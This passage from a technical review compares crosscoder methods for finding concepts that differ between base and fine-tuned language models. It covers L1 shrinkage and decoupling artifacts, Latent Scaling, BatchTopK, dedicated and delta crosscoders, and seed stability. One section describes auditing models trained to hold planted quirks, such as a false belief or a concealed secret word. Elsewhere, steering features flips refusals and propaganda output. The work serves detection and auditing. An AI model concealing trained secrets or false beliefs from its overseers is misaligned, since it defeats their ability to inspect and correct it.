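Adding the two lengths encourages features to be exclusive to one model. An ordinary SAE trained on both activation vectors joined end to end would instead penalize the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}$. If the chat direction has length 1, lengthening the base direction from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1 but the square root by only about 0.005. Many directions that would stay short under the ordinary penalty therefore become zero under the crosscoder's.

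With this L1 loss and 73,728 features, the crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had 53,569 shared features, 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only features. If each chat-only feature were a new concept, chat training would have added about 3,000 concepts at that layer.

### How an L1 penalty invents a new concept

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which a concept present in both models can end up with a chat-only feature.

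They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, along the same direction, and its feature has activation 1 whenever the concept is present. Let $\lambda$ be 0.6. If the base direction has length $n$, the base model's part of the loss, with squared error, is

$$(0.3 - n)^2 + 0.6\,n$$

This is smallest at $n = 0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.7. The feature then has a relative decoder norm of 1 and counts as chat-only, even though the concept existed before chat training at almost a third of its later strength. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

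The other failure, latent decoupling (a "latent" is a feature), can occur without any difference in strength. Suppose both models represent apology when given a letter of apology, and the chat model also represents it when given a harmful request. A crosscoder can describe this with one shared feature for the letters and one chat-only feature for the requests. It can instead use a chat-only feature that is active on both kinds of text and a base-only feature that is active on the letters.

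If every nonzero decoder direction has length 1 and every active feature has activation 1, the penalty on a letter is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$ for the shared feature and $(1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2$ for the two single-model features in the other solution. On a harmful request, both solutions have one chat-only feature active, so the penalties are equal there too. Reconstruction is also identical, so both dictionaries have the same L1 loss, but in the second dictionary apology looks like a concept that chat training created.

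An L1 crosscoder could make it look as if one concept was lost and another gained even between two copies of the same model. A single shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has exactly the same loss as a pair of features that are each exclusive to one model.

### Testing whether a feature is really new

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a chat-only feature they can find in the base model's activations. Their test, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's activation and chat direction and looks for the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y$, one for each token:

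$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum \lVert \beta\, z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum z_j\,(y \cdot d_j^{\text{chat}})}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum z_j^2}$$

They compute $\beta$ once with vectors from the base model and once with vectors from the chat model, then divide the base value by the chat value. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that exists only in the chat model and near 1 for a feature present equally in both.

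Using different target vectors separates the two failures. If the penalty shrank the base direction to zero, the concept should appear in the base model's reconstruction error, so the error ratio uses the reconstruction errors, leaving out the feature's own contribution. This ratio is 0.3 in the shrinkage example. If other features reconstruct the concept in the base model, it should appear in the reconstruction itself, so the reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructed activations. If letters make up 60% of the tokens on which the chat-only apology feature is active, its reconstruction ratio is 0.6.

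Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the chat model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, and neither example meets both conditions.

On Gemma, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features (67%) also failed the test, with ratios above 0.6. The test itself uses a stricter cutoff, so more may fail, and at most about 1,000 of the 3,176 apparent new concepts could be genuine by this measure.

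There is also direct evidence of decoupling in 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. Separate features may be right for those pairs, since the models seem to represent the same thing but use it on different text. Pairs this similar are also too rare to explain most of the failures. The base model's share of a concept is probably more often spread over several other features.

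Latent Scaling can miss a concept that rotated. It measures the concept only along the chat direction, so if the base model represents the concept at full strength but in a direction 70 degrees away, the reconstruction ratio is about 0.34 and the feature passes as chat-only. Large rotations between these two models seem uncommon, because 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions.

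### What BatchTopK changes

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder lengths. Across each batch, it keeps the features with the largest activations, after multiplying each activation by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths. Nothing then pushes a short but useful base direction to zero. The limit on active features also discourages decoupling, because on a letter of apology the shared solution uses one active feature and the split solution uses two.

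Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, with the same dictionary size and about the same number of active features. It had 134 chat-only features, compared with 3,176 for the L1 crosscoder. Only one of the 134 failed, which again means it had a ratio above 0.6. The other model pairs show the same pattern.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the later model | Failing | BatchTopK: exclusive to the later model | Failing |
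|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The L1 crosscoder would have credited medical training with 246 new concepts, of which 235 fail the test.

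The two Gemma crosscoders differed in initialization as well as loss function. Their decoder directions started at length 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues found crucial for getting each to converge. The shrinkage and decoupling calculations don't depend on these starting lengths, and they show that an L1 penalty is enough to make an old concept look new.

The loss also affects how far concepts seem to have rotated. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Both crosscoders used the same base and chat models, so neither figure is a direct measure of how much chat training moved the concepts.

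Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms and found that, at every threshold, more of them passed Latent Scaling than in the L1 set. Many features that look specific to the chat model therefore lie below the 0.9 cutoff, so 134 is not the number of concepts that chat training added.

### Whether the exclusive features matter to the chat model

A feature can pass Latent Scaling and still have no effect on the model's behaviour. To find out which features account for the difference in behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of a set of features, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the unmodified chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

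In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine measured tokens of each response, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest norms did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. So the L1 crosscoder did contain features for real changes, but they could not be identified by their decoder norms.

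The crosscoders also failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over whole responses that part carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as their features did. A concept that chat training added could be in that part and have no feature.

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features have a clear meaning. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings. Adding the direction of a feature for harmful requests made the chat model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese.

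About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Kissane and colleagues had trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models and layer, using text without those markers. It had 265 chat-only features out of 16,384, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, who think the missing markers and the smaller dictionary may explain part of the gap. A researcher who leaves a kind of text out of the comparison may therefore miss the concepts that the later model uses on it.

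Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an older concept that the chat model now uses on different tokens. This would be true even of a crosscoder that scored perfectly on these tests. In the apology example, the correct dictionary has a chat-only feature for harmful requests, although the base model already had the concept.

### The opposite bias

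In two of the five comparisons above, BatchTopK found no exclusive features. The extra training may have added no concepts, but BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature lowers the total loss by 1.2.

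They tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own budget of active features. The crosscoder then had more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, 5% of the 131,072 features belong to model A, 5% to model B, and the rest are shared. A feature reserved for A has a decoder direction of exactly zero in B and gets no training signal from B's reconstruction error.

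Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new crosscoder on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each simulated model. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features. The new crosscoder also found more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. But it usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to reserved features, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to find unsafe behaviour, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

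In a comparison of two real models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder had no feature that was strictly exclusive to either. Among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, a feature's Qwen direction was typically still about an eighth as long as its Llama direction.

They tested how exclusive a feature was to one model by trying to transfer it to the other. They trained a linear map between the models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and applied it to the feature's direction. Then they steered each model with its version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved parts of the dictionary got the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided features of the ordinary crosscoder did.

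This score can also be high because the map failed. In one published example, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about floating islands. The mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the feature got the top exclusivity score. But Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken give a similar caution. An exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no linear counterpart in the other, but the other model may still represent the concept.

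Some of the exclusive features corresponded to real differences in behaviour. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening one of its features made it write Chinese government propaganda, and weakening that feature made it answer more truthfully. A Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals over copyright, a difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't known to look for.

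But they report that most of the exclusive features don't capture a meaningful difference. The design fixes the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number isn't a finding. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder trained on two copies of one model would still reserve about 6,550 features for each copy. A researcher needs evidence from outside the crosscoder, such as steering, before treating an exclusive feature as a difference between the models.

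### Small changes from narrow training

The bias towards shared features matters most when training changes the model very little. If developers fine-tune a model on a few false facts, for example, the changed activations are rare and small. A feature for them barely lowers the reconstruction error, so shared features fill nearly all of the dictionary.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models. They split the dictionary into 20% shared and 80% non-shared features. If $\delta$ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, the extra term is

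$$L_\delta = \Big\lVert\, \delta - \sum_{j \in \text{non-shared}} z_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared features, so they can help with reconstruction but can't account for the difference. To make differences more common in the training data, Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

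They tested the method on ten models trained to have a narrow quirk, such as a false belief, a secret word to conceal, or a preference learned from number sequences. In each model, they examined only the three non-shared features with the most one-sided decoder lengths. They report finding features that strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour in every setting, while earlier crosscoders yielded none with comparable effects. The results didn't depend much on dictionary size, and were qualitatively the same when the crosscoder's training text excluded the fine-tuning data.

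The extra term can make a stronger concept look like a new one. Suppose fine-tuning raises a concept's strength from 1.0 to 1.2. A shared feature with decoder lengths of 1.0 and 1.2 reconstructs both models perfectly, but leaves an extra loss of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Using a shared feature with equal lengths and adding a non-shared feature with lengths of 0 and 0.2 removes that loss. The second feature would then seem exclusive to the fine-tuned model. (A single non-shared feature with lengths of 1.0 and 1.2 would also remove it, without this illusion.)

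Kassem and colleagues therefore also steer the base model with the same directions. If the behaviour appears there too, fine-tuning probably made the model use a direction that already had this effect, which is different from learning a new concept.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

A researcher can train a single crosscoder on a series of more than two checkpoints. Each feature then has one activation per token, shared across checkpoints, and a separate decoder vector $d_j^{(t)}$ for each checkpoint $t$. The lengths of these vectors show when the feature's contribution begins, grows or disappears, and the angles between them show how far it rotated, which can help distinguish a rotated concept from a lost one.

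The choice of text should not affect which features appear in the joint dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia's readout weights, but the loss and the starting weights still can.

For activations, shrinkage can make a concept seem to emerge later in training than it did. Suppose a concept's strength grows steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 training steps, and the penalty removes 0.3 from every decoder length, as in the earlier example. The concept's feature then has a length of zero until step 3,000. With a penalty one third as strong, the same concept would seem to emerge at step 1,000. An abrupt appearance may therefore come from the penalty, so researchers should check whether the step at which a concept appears changes with the penalty.

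Having a single activation for all checkpoints also makes it hard to represent a concept whose meaning changes. The "firm" feature in SAE-Track, for example, narrowed to the "company" sense, but a crosscoder feature has to be active on the same tokens at every checkpoint. A crosscoder could represent this change with one feature for the company sense, which lasts throughout, and another for the solid sense, which disappears. The narrowing would then look like the loss of a concept on a chart of decoder lengths.

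### Do crosscoder features recur under a new seed?

Joint training removes the seed as a difference between the two models, but a new seed can still give a different joint dictionary. This can affect a claim about change, because a feature may not reappear or may reappear with a different label.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen crosscoder with two more seeds, reserving 5% of features for each model. The broad feature for alignment with the Chinese government appeared in all three runs. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three, as did each of the narrower features for Chinese political positions, such as the status of Taiwan.

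These counts slightly overstate how reliably the features reappear, because they include the run in which the researchers first found the features. In the two new runs, the American exceptionalism feature appeared once. The broad feature appeared in both, but this is weak evidence that it reappears reliably, since a feature with only a 0.7 probability of reappearing in each run would appear in both 49% of the time.

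Two more runs changed the size of the reserved parts, one to 1% of features for each model and the other to 3%. The two main features appeared in both runs, but some of the narrower ones did not. Across all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. Someone who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed one of these differences, so the absence of an exclusive feature is weak evidence that two models agree.

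The synthetic test averaged its results over five seeds, but an average recovery rate doesn't show whether each seed recovered the same concepts. Minder and colleagues report one crosscoder of each type for each pair of models. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder supports the finding by Minder and colleagues that L1 produces false chat-only features, but it used a different dictionary size and different text, so it can't show how many individual features recur.

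On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found BatchTopK SAEs much less stable than ReLU+L1 SAEs, which is a reason to expect BatchTopK crosscoders to vary more than L1 crosscoders. If they do, the loss that produces fewer false exclusive features also makes the dictionary depend more on the seed.

With an L1 loss, however, whether a feature is labelled shared or chat-only may depend on the seed. A shared feature and a decoupled pair have the same loss, so training may reach either one depending on the starting weights. The percent-sign feature could then recur under every seed, with a good description each time, but be shared in some runs and chat-only in others. To claim that a concept is new, a researcher would have to show that its feature is exclusive to one model under most seeds, not only that it reappears.

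The comparison within and between checkpoints described for separate SAEs needs a different control for crosscoders. Two checkpoints saved a few steps apart would be a better control than two copies of one model, because their activations differ slightly while their concepts can hardly have changed. With two copies, any exclusive feature would be false, but a crosscoder set up like that of Minder and colleagues could never produce one. They start both models' encoders and decoders from the same weights, so with identical activations the two halves would get identical updates and stay identical. The control would therefore miss any false exclusive features that the loss creates in a real comparison.
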